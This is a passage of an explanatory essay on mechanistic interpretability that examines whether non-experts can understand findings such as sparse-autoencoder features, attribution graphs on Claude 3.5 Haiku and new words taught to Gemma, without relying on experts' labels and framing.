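# Whether findings about the inside of neural networks can be understood without experts' concepts

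## What there is to read inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the insides of trained neural networks to find out how they work. A neural network takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them in successive layers, and outputs other numbers. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of constants used in the arithmetic. So the people who build a chatbot have no design document that explains why it gave a particular answer. *Unboxing the Black Box*, an introductory review by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), defines the field as "studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into human-understandable algorithms".

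The definition leaves open who the translation is for. Most of the field's tools are designed for researchers who already know the vocabulary. A further question is whether non-experts, people without training in machine-learning research, could understand the findings directly or only through the words, displays and questions that experts supply.

### The parts and their names

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Every layer then revises these lists, partly by using a component called attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, and partly by transforming each list on its own. Finally, a fixed matrix turns the final list into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to choose the next token.

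An **activation** is the number, or list of numbers, that a component produces for a given input. A **unit** is a single component whose output researchers can measure, such as one neuron or, in a network that processes images, one feature map (a grid of numbers recording how strongly one filter responds at each place in the image). Many neurons do not respond to just one recognisable thing, and the same neuron may respond strongly to several things that people would consider unrelated. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and it has led them to shift their attention from neurons towards features.

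A **feature** is a pattern of activation that researchers treat as one item of what the network represents. It may span many neurons, and there may or may not be a word for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, uses the term more narrowly, for any representation in a model that corresponds to a concept people can interpret. Read strictly, that would settle part of this report's question by definition, since nothing uninterpretable could count as a feature. The broader definition avoids this problem, though the survey's wording probably shouldn't be read so strictly, because the survey also allows for concepts that have no natural human description.

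The usual tool for finding features is a **sparse autoencoder** (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned set. If *h* is the activation, the SAE approximates it as

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, a list of numbers as long as *h*, and each *z* is the amount of that direction present for this input. The set normally holds many more directions than *h* has numbers, but for any one input almost every *z* is zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared difference between *h* and the sum, plus a penalty that grows with the total size of the *z* values. The resulting features have numbers but no names, and the training objective does not measure whether people can understand them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that unreadable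 directions would satisfy the objective equally well if they rebuilt the activations from as few items.

A **circuit** is a set of connected features and other components that together carry out an identifiable part of a computation. In an example that Barez and colleagues use several times, a model receives the sequence A B C A B and has to continue it with C. Two attention heads, which are sub-parts of the attention component, can do this together. One head adds to each token's list a trace of the token before it, so the list for C carries a trace of B. The other head, working at the final B, finds the earlier position whose list carries a trace of B, which is C, and raises the score of C as the next token.

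Methods for examining all this either observe the network or interfere with it. The **logit lens**, which only observes, takes the matrix that normally converts the final layer's list into token scores and applies it to an earlier layer's list. This shows the words the model would output if it stopped there. The result is approximate, because an intermediate list may not be in the form that the last step requires. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for non-experts, also warns that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first halfway through, and that information the model depends on may never appear as a top-ranked word.

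**Activation patching** involves changing a network's activations while it runs. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation, at one layer and one token, replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts in that setting. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else. Researchers can therefore use patching to test whether a model uses the information that the logit lens suggests it represents.

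A newer kind of tool, the **activation verbaliser**, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations, or answer questions about them, in ordinary language.

### One feature in four stages

Suppose a research team trains an SAE on a middle layer of a language model, and one of the resulting features is number 4,117. The feature is invented, but the steps are the usual ones.

Feature 4,117 begins as a column of numbers. For the six words of "The lease expires on 31 March", the numbers are 0, 0, 2.1, 3.8, 6.4 and 7.0. A reader can see that they rise towards the end, but not much else. People have already shaped these numbers, raw as they look, by choosing which layer to examine, how many directions the SAE may learn, how heavy the penalty should be and which texts to train it on. Another team with other settings might have no feature quite like 4,117.

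Next comes a list of **top-activating examples**, the inputs, among those searched, that make the feature respond most strongly. The team runs a large collection of text through the model, sorts by the feature's value and prints the top of the list:

- Offer ends at midnight on Sunday
- Applications close on 1 June
- Return the form by Friday
- Use by 12 August

Almost anyone can now see something in the examples, but the team has supplied the collection, the sorting rule, the cut-off, and the amount of surrounding text. Sorting by strength also hides every weak response, and there may be far more of those. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper worry about such lists in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field's unsolved problems. What a reader thinks the examples have in common depends on the reader's beliefs, so a person may project a familiar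 concept onto a model that is using an unfamiliar one.

Somebody then writes "deadlines" next to the number. This is a **label**, a word or phrase that a person or a language model attaches to a unit, a feature or a group of features. It brings in a concept from outside the network and implies a prediction about every sentence that is not on the list. "A day or date after a short preposition" or "notices addressed to the public" would fit the four examples just as well. Research teams have routines for choosing labels and tests of how well they fit, but the column of numbers does not determine which of these labels to choose.

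The last stage is a claim about what the feature does: the model uses feature 4,117 to work out that a late application will fail. No list of examples can support this, because the list only shows what goes along with the feature's being active. The team has to intervene. It might take the prompt "Applications closed on 1 June. Maria applied on 3 June, so her application was", set the feature to zero, and compare

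effect = *M*(normal run) − *M*(altered run)

where *M* is the probability that the model gives to "rejected". At this point the team has added a question, a prompt, a replacement value (zero is one choice, the feature's average another), a quantity to measure, and the causal verb "uses". If the probability falls, the claim has some support on this prompt. Other parts of the model may still do the same work elsewhere.

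Either the label or the claim can also be wrong while the other is right. The label "deadlines" describes what activates the feature, while the claim is about what happens once it is active. Sharkey and colleagues want descriptions to cover both, and want researchers to treat each one as a hypothesis until somebody has tested it.

### What experts add, and what a reader gains

**Framing** here means everything that experts add to a measurement so that someone can understand it. There are three kinds, which are easy to confuse: the display, the vocabulary, and the question with its limits.

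The display is how results are arranged on the page. Researchers usually show logit-lens results as a heatmap, a coloured grid with layers along one side and tokens along the other, though a plain list of words would show some of the same content. Displays also leave things out. Barez and colleagues note that a graph of features and their influences on each other can have so many points and lines that researchers must prune or cluster it before anyone can follow it.

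The word "deadlines" comes from the vocabulary used to describe the network. The logit lens also depends on a vocabulary, even though its words come from the model itself, because it can express an activation only as single tokens. If an activation carries something like "this is a clause in a contract", the lens has to reduce that to a single token or fail to show it.

When people pass on a finding, the question it answers and the limits of that question are the easiest parts to lose. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of patching between "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". The experiment can locate what makes the difference between Rome and Paris, but not what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. Someone who sees the result without the question could easily mistake it for a map of everything the model does when asked about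 capitals.

These are worth distinguishing because a non-expert may struggle with one and manage the others. A person might be confused by a heatmap but understand the same words in a list, and that would be little evidence of whether they needed an expert's concepts.

"Understanding" needs dividing up too. Someone who has studied feature 4,117 might be able to do any of the following:

- predict how strongly it will respond to a new sentence, say "The milk goes off on Tuesday";
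- name the pattern;
- say what role the feature plays in producing the model's output;
- say what the evidence does not show, for instance whether the feature matters in any prompt besides Maria's.

None of these guarantees the next. After seeing twenty examples, a person may predict well without having a word for the pattern, just as people can judge the grammar of their own language without knowing the rules. Another person may repeat the word "deadlines" without knowing whether the milk counts. **Forward simulation** means using an explanation to predict how a network or unit will respond to a new input, and it is simple to score. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much an explanation helps by taking the share of correct predictions people make with it and subtracting the share they make without it. They caution that the choice of people to test matters, because an explanation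 that is clear to interpretability researchers may be opaque to specialists in another subject, and vice versa.

People set different standards for what counts as understanding a network. Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network's decision-making only if they can use their knowledge of the mechanism to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. By that standard, naming a feature well is at most a first step towards understanding the network.

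### Legible and faithful

A finding is **legible** to a reader who can draw a definite claim from it, whether or not the claim is true. A description is **faithful** if it matches what the network computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes a similar distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people. Legibility is a weaker requirement than plausibility, since a reader can understand exactly what a label implies without believing it.

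Jacovi and Goldberg also invent an explanation that is legible but not faithful. A system highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and make better decisions with the system than without it. Anyone can read the display as a claim that the model relied on these words, even though the highlighting has no connection with how the model reached its answer. The example is extreme, but it shows that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being true.

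The reverse case is a complete list of a network's weights together with the rules for combining them. The list and rules describe the computation exactly, but hardly anyone could infer anything from them about what the network will do with Maria's application.

How legible an interpretation is depends on the reader, but how faithful it is to the model does not. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because every interpretation is an approximation and loses something, and that the useful question is whether an interpretation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the interpretation. So even if "deadlines" looks like a natural label for the four sentences, that is no evidence that the model treats them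 as deadlines.

### People who rely on findings they did not produce

The researcher who labelled feature 4,117 knows how long the list of examples was and what it left out, but most people who act on the label will not. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, with an interpretation that the judge believes is the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst possible outcome, worse than one that nobody could follow. Sharkey and colleagues expect the readership to widen to include auditors searching a model for bias or safety problems and ordinary users with a dashboard of internal features beside the chat window.

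The people who supply explanations may also want something from their readers. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility, which others see as a property of the explanation, as an incentive of the explainer, and warns that the explainer's goals may not match the reader's. Sharkey and colleagues note that companies publish selectively and often have money at stake. They report that lobbyists have used the field's modest progress to argue against AI regulation, by falsely claiming that recent advances had dealt with the "black box" problem.

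Šekrst and Geld worry about regulators in particular. They argue that a regulator who has read that a tool reveals a model's true thoughts will treat its output as testimony and the absence of alarming output as exoneration. An auditor who has only a page of clear labels might well make the second mistake, but knowing what the method could have missed would probably prevent it.

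## Where experts' concepts enter the research

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish concept-based interpretability from reverse engineering. In concept-based interpretability, researchers search a network for concepts that people listed beforehand, so a concept missing from the list cannot turn up in the results. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts and then work out what each part does. Here, human concepts enter later, when people read, sort and name what the software has found.

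### Concepts chosen beforehand

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, is an early example of the concept-based approach. It works on networks that process images. The researchers start from a large collection of pictures in which people have outlined and named things, such as lamps, grass and ceilings. They run the pictures through the network and mark the places where a given unit responds above a high cut-off. Then they compare the marked area with the area that people gave each name:

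overlap = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in at least one of them

Suppose a unit responds strongly on 1,000 pixels across the collection, people have labelled 1,500 pixels "lamp", and 500 pixels are in both groups. The two groups cover 2,000 pixels in total, so the overlap is 500 ÷ 2,000 = 0.25. People have labelled 4,000 pixels "ceiling", and the unit responds strongly on 600 of them, so that overlap is 600 ÷ 4,400, or about 0.14. The unit therefore gets the name "lamp", although it shares more pixels with "ceiling".

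A unit that responds to anything round and bright, including headlights and the moon, will still come out as a mediocre lamp detector if nobody outlined "round bright things" in the images. A low score is therefore hard to interpret, because the unit may respond to nothing recognisable, or the list of concepts may lack the right one. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe Network Dissection as an indirect measure of interpretability because it measures how well neurons line up with a large set of expected concepts.

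A **probe** needs no outlines. It is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect a concept from a network's activations. To look for deadlines, the researcher might collect 200 sentences that contain a deadline and 200 that don't, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to tell the two sets apart. In the simplest case the probe multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight and adds up the results:

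score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + *w*₃*h*₃ + … + *b*

A positive score means "deadline", but the probe learns what a deadline is only from the 400 sentences. If nearly all the deadline sentences contain a date and few of the others do, a probe that detects dates will do very well, and the researcher may report that the model represents deadlines. Adding dates that aren't deadlines ("She was born on 12 August") and deadlines without dates ("Apply before the snow melts") would help, but someone has to think of these examples. Sharkey and colleagues list the need for carefully chosen data and well-defined concepts among the field's open problems, and warn that probes detect correlations, not causes.

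Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, partly addresses causes. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on define a direction among the possible activations, called the concept activation vector. Suppose a researcher has obtained one for "striped" from a folder of striped pictures and a folder of random ones. For each picture of a zebra, the researcher calculates whether moving the activations slightly in the striped direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". If it would for 80 pictures out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.8. According to Dreyer and colleagues, a linear probe only detects that a model encodes a concept, while TCAV can also quantify whether the model uses it. "Striped" still means whatever the pictures in the researcher's striped folder have in common.

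Neither technique examines the parts of the network that are unrelated to the chosen concept. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Someone testing such a model with probes would probably try fins, scales and water, and would have no reason to collect images of fingers.

Researchers still build tools this way. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, present a dashboard for finding neurons that respond to predefined concepts. They tried it on TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, using records of visits to a hospital emergency department. Their concepts were diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases. For every pair of a neuron and a code, the tool computes a *saliency*, which is the strength of the statistical association on a scale from 0 to 1, and then

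selectivity = saliency for this code ÷ total saliency for all codes on the list

A neuron might have a saliency of 0.10 for circulatory diseases, 0.06 for mental disorders and 0.04 for cancers. Its selectivity for circulatory diseases is its saliency for them divided by the total, or 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.5. If someone adds "arrived by ambulance" to the list of concepts, and the neuron's saliency for it is 0.20, selectivity for circulatory diseases drops to 0.25. The neuron now appears most selective for ambulance arrivals, though nothing in the network has changed.

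Knauer and colleagues acknowledge this limit, stating that selectivity depends on the size of the list and accounts only for the concepts on it. Their results show the effect of size, since the 24 broadest codes received higher selectivity values than the hundreds of detailed ones. The team also shuffled the data repeatedly to see how strong an association chance alone would produce, and fewer than 1% of the neurons passed that test. Shuffling cannot reveal whether a better concept was missing from the list.

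One of the best-performing neurons responded to code E87, "other disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance". The word "other" shows that the category depends partly on how the classification's editors divided up diseases. The neuron responded clearly less strongly to a neighbouring code, volume depletion, so the boundary may well match something in the network. Still, a reader without medical training would need help understanding both the name and the boundary.

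Automated labelling still depends on a list of concepts that people write. Dreyer and colleagues' method, SemanticLens, collects the images that most activate a neuron and passes them to a second model that can compare images with text. It then gives the neuron the closest label from a predefined set, or no label if none is close enough. Dreyer and colleagues describe the method as working without human input, which is true of the matching. But people write the labels and, in an audit, decide which concepts are valid grounds for a decision and which are spurious. The neurons that match none of the expected concepts are probably the more interesting output, because SemanticLens links each one to its images, which people can then inspect.

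### One published graph, step by step

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without being given a list of concepts, and people name the features afterwards. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic extended this approach from single features to **attribution graphs**, which trace how features influence one another while a model answers a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the technique, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Both papers report what the researchers did by hand.

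The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would reason from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

To find out, the team trained a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rebuilds an activation, while a transcoder uses features to imitate part of the computation. This one imitates the part of each layer that transforms each token's list of numbers separately. Replacing those parts with the transcoder's 30 million features gives a "replacement model", which is easier to read than the original but only approximates it. For the largest transcoder trained on Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues report a reconstruction error of about 22%. The team adds a correction for each prompt and keeps attention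 fixed at its values from the original run so that the output matches exactly, though the steps leading to that output may still differ from the original's.

With all this fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of *s* on *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

If *s* has an activation of 3 and the weight is 0.5, *s* contributes 1.5 to the input of *t*. The software computes every such contribution and draws it as a line between two points, and no step so far has required a word like "Texas".

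The complete graph is far too large to look at, with up to millions of lines even for a short prompt, so the next step is pruning. A program adds up each point's influence on the output along all direct and indirect paths, then removes the weakest points and lines. The default settings in *Circuit Tracing* typically leave a tenth of the points and one line in 500. People choose the cut-offs, and Ameisen and colleagues call their choice arbitrary, a manual compromise between keeping important paths and having a graph that someone can interpret. The limits of human readers therefore affect the finding before anyone has named anything. For a prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 points and a "completeness score" of 0.87, which measures roughly how much of the important input comes from features still in the graph. Heavy pruning left 27 points and a score of 0.58.

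To label a feature, a researcher looks at excerpts from public text collections that activate it, strongly or less strongly, and at the tokens it most directly promotes. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Features in the early layers tend to respond to particular words, and those in the late layers tend to promote particular words, so both kinds are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so the researchers may also consult their connections in the graph. This is a bit circular, because the labels will later help to explain those connections.

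Even with labels, there are too many features to follow. The researchers therefore collect features with a similar role into groups, which they call **supernodes**, and they do this by hand. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes what went into the main ones for the Dallas prompt:

- "capital" contains four features that respond most strongly to the exact word, others that respond to the idea in Chinese or in several languages at once, and a few more;
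- "Texas" contains features for various Texas-related contexts, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin;
- "say a capital" contains features that promote the names of capitals, including one whose most promoted tokens look unrelated but which often activates just before the name of a country's capital;
- "say Austin" includes a feature that activates on landmarks in central Texas.

The landmark feature belongs with "Texas" if judged by the texts that activate it. The researchers put it in "say Austin" instead because it promotes "Austin" more than any other token, and they thought that mattered more for this prompt. Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them depends on what the researcher is trying to explain.

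Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering the features, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. Another of their experiments shows why they need groups. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. "Say 'during'" became a single item only after a person grouped features that each covered some of the prompts.

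The finished diagram has a handful of boxes. "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "capital" leads to "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" together lead to "Austin", partly through "say Austin". "Dallas" also leads to "say Austin" by a shortcut that skips "Texas".

Ameisen and colleagues call the grouping "inherently somewhat subjective", and Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Neither team measured how coherent the groups are. Ameisen and colleagues leave it to readers to check that the groupings are sensible, using an interactive display that Lindsey and colleagues admit takes some time to learn. Lindsey and colleagues also say that the method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes.

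The Dallas diagram uses ordinary words, so anyone who knows where Dallas is can follow it, unlike code E87. The researchers used their expertise to select and sort, but they sorted by concepts that most adults already have. Perhaps people without training could have named many of the same features from the same excerpts, but neither paper tested this.

### What an intervention does for a name

The diagram describes the replacement model. To check the diagram against Haiku itself, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value. They fixed the names and the groups before measuring any results, so they could not adjust a name to suit the outcome.

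Normally the model gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. According to the figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, suppressing the "Dallas" group made Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%) the most likely answers. These are still state capitals, but the model had apparently lost the information about which state was meant. The team also replaced the "Texas" features with features labelled "California" from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model then answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability. With features from a prompt about the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople" with 93% probability, though the researchers had to boost those features much more strongly than the California ones.

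This is good evidence that the "Texas" group affects the answer, and that its contents help determine which capital the model names. If the model had only memorised the sentence about Dallas, it would be hard to explain why it answered "Sacramento". But the software that performs the intervention only changes a set of numbered features, and never uses the word "Texas". All the percentages would have been the same if the team had called the group "the south-central United States", or just "group 12".

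Researchers can test a name for a group of features only after working out what it predicts, and two names can predict the same result. Both "Texas" and "the south-central United States" imply that suppressing the group will make "Austin" less likely. To choose between them, a researcher needs a case where the predictions differ, such as a prompt about the state containing Tulsa, which is Oklahoma. If the group stays inactive there, "Texas" is the better name. The excerpts already count against some other names, such as "the state the question is about", because the features activate on many kinds of text about Texas, not only on questions.

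Some apparent confirmations are also weaker than they look. Ameisen and colleagues explain that when attention stays fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is "nearly forced" to agree with the graph, because the experiment and the graph use the same weights. Suppose the graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word. If a researcher suppresses A, a drop in B is almost guaranteed, so the test is whether C and the word also respond. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output. The switch from Austin to Albany is therefore better evidence than a drop in the "Texas" group's activity.

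The tests are coarse too. Researchers usually change several features at once, check whether the effect goes in the predicted direction, and try a range of layers before choosing the one with the largest effect. When Ameisen and colleagues instead suppressed features one by one on 20 prompts, the graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another correlated reasonably well with the measured effects (0.72, where 1 would mean an identical ranking). In other experiments, the replacement model's responses drifted away from the original's over successive layers.

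Arithmetic is a rare case in which researchers can check the names they give to features. For prompts such as "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues could plot a feature's activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they had instead guessed what features meant from text excerpts, they made what they call numerous mistakes. They took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" because the number that came next in the excerpts ended in 5. The feature actually responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so it does not respond to 7 + 8, which also ends in 5.

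In this case there is even a mathematical reason to reject the wrong name. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the total input to a feature when the two numbers end in *x* and *y*. If the feature reads the digits directly, each digit makes its own separate contribution, and so

*f*(6, 9) + *f*(7, 8) = *f*(6, 8) + *f*(7, 9)

A feature for "the sum ends in 5" would need both terms on the left to be positive. But then at least one term on the right would be positive too, so the feature would also respond to a sum ending in 4 or 6. No feature computed directly from the digits can therefore represent "the sum ends in 5". The network needs an intermediate step, which includes the feature for 6 and 9.

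Suppressing the feature on 36 + 59 would not have exposed the mistake, since under either name we would expect the model to have trouble producing the final 5. Interventions can also suggest explanations that fail a second test. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 in 59 should give 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise treating such numerology with caution. They also ask how much worse the labelling errors must be for something like refusals, where there are dozens of similar features and nobody can plot every possible input.

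### Provisional names

Some researchers try to depend less on people reading excerpts. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) criticizes work on circuits for still relying on manual inspection, and proposes WeightLens, which describes features from the network's weights. WeightLens finds tokens whose connection to a feature is unusually strong, runs each through the model, keeps those that activate the feature, and merges different forms of the same word. The description is a list of words from the model's own vocabulary, so no expert has to supply a concept. The paper reports that these descriptions match or beat existing ones for features that depend on particular tokens. WeightLens would probably describe a feature for the word "capital" much better than one for deadlines. For features that depend on context, the paper uses a second method, which isolates the relevant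 parts of a text and then asks a language model what they have in common.

The usual defence of expert naming is that every science names things before it understands them. In 1665 Robert Hooke used the word "cells" for the empty compartments he saw in a slice of cork, and biologists kept the word while changing almost everything they meant by it. Lindsey and colleagues similarly liken their tools to a microscope, describe interpretability as a field still looking for the right abstractions, and point out that descriptive work led to many of biology's conceptual advances. They limit the analogy, since biologists now have a clear definition of a cell but nobody has a clear definition of a feature. Ameisen and colleagues add the practical argument that even imperfect labels let them find significant structure in the graphs.

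The defence is convincing as long as people can still examine what was named. Hooke's successors could cut another slice of cork. A researcher who doubts the label "the sum ends in 5" can return to the numbered feature, plot it and rename it, and the earlier measurements remain valid. The defence is weaker for a supernode, because the name and the grouping depend on each other. If researchers moved the landmark feature from "say Austin" to "Texas", they would have to recalculate the strength of the lines between the boxes. The defence is weakest where the concepts came first, because further measurement with the same diagnosis codes cannot produce any other kind of concept.

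The defence also assumes that people who use the name can revise it, but they can't if they have only the diagram, with "Texas" printed in a box.

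## Arguments over whether human words fit what networks represent

The doubts in the previous section were about whether somebody had picked the right existing word, such as "lamp" or "Texas". Sometimes no existing word may be right. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines have different concepts, and that researchers will need to invent words for what they find inside networks. If that is true, familiar words will mislead outsiders, and experts do not yet have better ones to offer.

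### The case for new words

The argument uses two overlapping sets of concepts, those that people have (*H*) and those that a machine has (*M*). The difference *M* − *H* contains the concepts that only the machine has. For example, in 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, surprised expert players with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, which it went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo recognised a general pattern in the position that nobody had thought of and that people still don't understand.

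They assume that *H* and *M* differ, so the paper isn't evidence for that difference. They also expect that even apparently shared concepts would differ on careful inspection, which, read strictly, would leave nothing in the overlap. But two people's concepts of a good joke probably differ too, and they can still talk about jokes. A label works if the two concepts are close enough for the reader's purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg say much the same about faithfulness.

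The point about confirmation bias is more convincing. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single unit whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Anyone who hears that name will probably assume that the unit handles irony and faint praise roughly as a person would. Hewitt and colleagues would call the concept sentiment*ₘ*, to remind readers that it probably differs from ours in undiscovered ways. The new name is less legible, because it mostly serves as a warning and lacks the definite, though possibly false, claim that "sentiment" conveys.

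Hewitt and colleagues' other argument is about how much detail a word should carry. They compare a complete mechanistic account of a network to a word for the exact position of every chair around one table, which would almost never be useful. They compare testing only the network's outputs to the word "thing", which is useful everywhere but conveys little. They want words in between, which people can reuse and combine with the words they already have. They accept that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. Drawing on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, they add that a new word succeeds only if its meaning is just beyond what the learner knows.

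### Words taught to a model

Hewitt and colleagues tried the idea on Gemma, a family of openly available language models from Google. They added one new token to the model's vocabulary and put it into prompts, each paired with a preferred and a rejected response. They then adjusted the token's embedding, the list of numbers the model first assigns to it, until the model favoured the preferred kind of response. They changed no other numbers in the model, so it behaves exactly as before when the new token is absent.

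One new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Gemma's responses never met the length limits on the test prompts when the request used "ensure", but many more did when it used the new word.

Another stood for diversity. The researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9 over and over. Someone guessing at random has this chance of having hit the right number after *n* guesses:

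1 − (8/9)ⁿ

This comes to 69% after 10 guesses and over 99% after 40. Gemma's guesses were nearly always 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance was only about 20%. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

In both cases people were conveying their own concept to the machine. The third word, good*ₘ*, was meant to convey a concept of the machine's to people. Gemma produced several responses to each of many instructions and scored them itself, and the researchers trained the word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. A request for an "extremely good*ₘ*" tiramisu recipe produced an effusive one. A request for an "extremely not good*ₘ*" recipe produced a refusal, a kind of response that Gemma often scored low. Nobody had trained the word in combination with "not", so it seems to behave like a word. Over 50 samples of each, Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely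 good*ₘ*" responses and 3.2 for "extremely not good*ₘ*" ones.

It is less clear what people learned from good*ₘ*. The researchers learned from Gemma's responses that it favors effusive language, and they reported this in ordinary English. They also gave no score for the plain phrase "extremely good", so we can't tell how much the new word added.

A follow-up the same year asked the model what its new words meant. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts, including single-sentence answers, flattery, wrong answers and frequent use of the word "like". They scored each word by

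share of gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) ÷ (score of training examples − normal score)

On average the new words closed 92% of the gap. In a test they call plug-in evaluation, the researchers then asked Gemma to describe each word and replaced the word in the prompt with that description, to see whether it had the same effect. The model had never seen a definition of any of the words, yet its longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average. The description did much worse for the "like" concept, closing 32% where the word itself closed 103%. Single-word synonyms were also weak, averaging 25% for the first one the model listed and 39% for the best one.

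The strangest synonym was "lack", which Gemma offered for the word that produced single-sentence answers. "Give me a lack answer" makes little sense to a person, but it cut Gemma's responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They make plain English descriptions risky to take literally, because a model may respond consistently to a familiar word in a way that no human reader would guess.

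The averages still suggest that a paragraph of existing words can achieve most of what a new word does. But all seven concepts were already familiar to people. The researchers had described each one in English to generate the training examples, so the 83% is weak evidence about concepts in *M* − *H*.

### Three objections

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that we need new words, but they allow that existing ones may be able to describe any concept. They say such a description could be long and cumbersome, and ask us to imagine describing a house every time instead of saying "house". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't support the "can't" in their title. It also applies mainly to people who will use the concept often, such as a researcher who mentions a feature fifty times a day. Someone reading a single audit needs the description anyway, because an expert would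 have to explain any new word.

Others hope for an exhaustive map that lists every feature and circuit in a model along with its function. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this won't scale to large models, and that biologists mapped all the neural connections of the worm *C. elegans* without coming to understand the worm. The comparison is imperfect, but in a way that strengthens their reply. A wiring diagram leaves out much of how the worm's neurons behave, while researchers can read every weight in a network and rerun it as often as they like. Researchers therefore already have the network's complete computation and still don't understand it. The map would have to add the functions, which somebody has to describe in words.

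The remaining objection is that the gap will close by itself as models improve. Recent models write poems, code and emails that earlier ones couldn't, so the overlap between *H* and *M* seems to have grown. Hewitt and colleagues answer that people still can't explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt may completely change the response. They also think superhuman machines will widen the gap, because such machines by definition do things we don't know how to do.

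A system can outperform people without having concepts that they lack. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at long division. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues give three possible sources of superhuman ability: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. Better performance alone isn't enough to determine which of them is responsible.

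### Whether different learners find the same concepts

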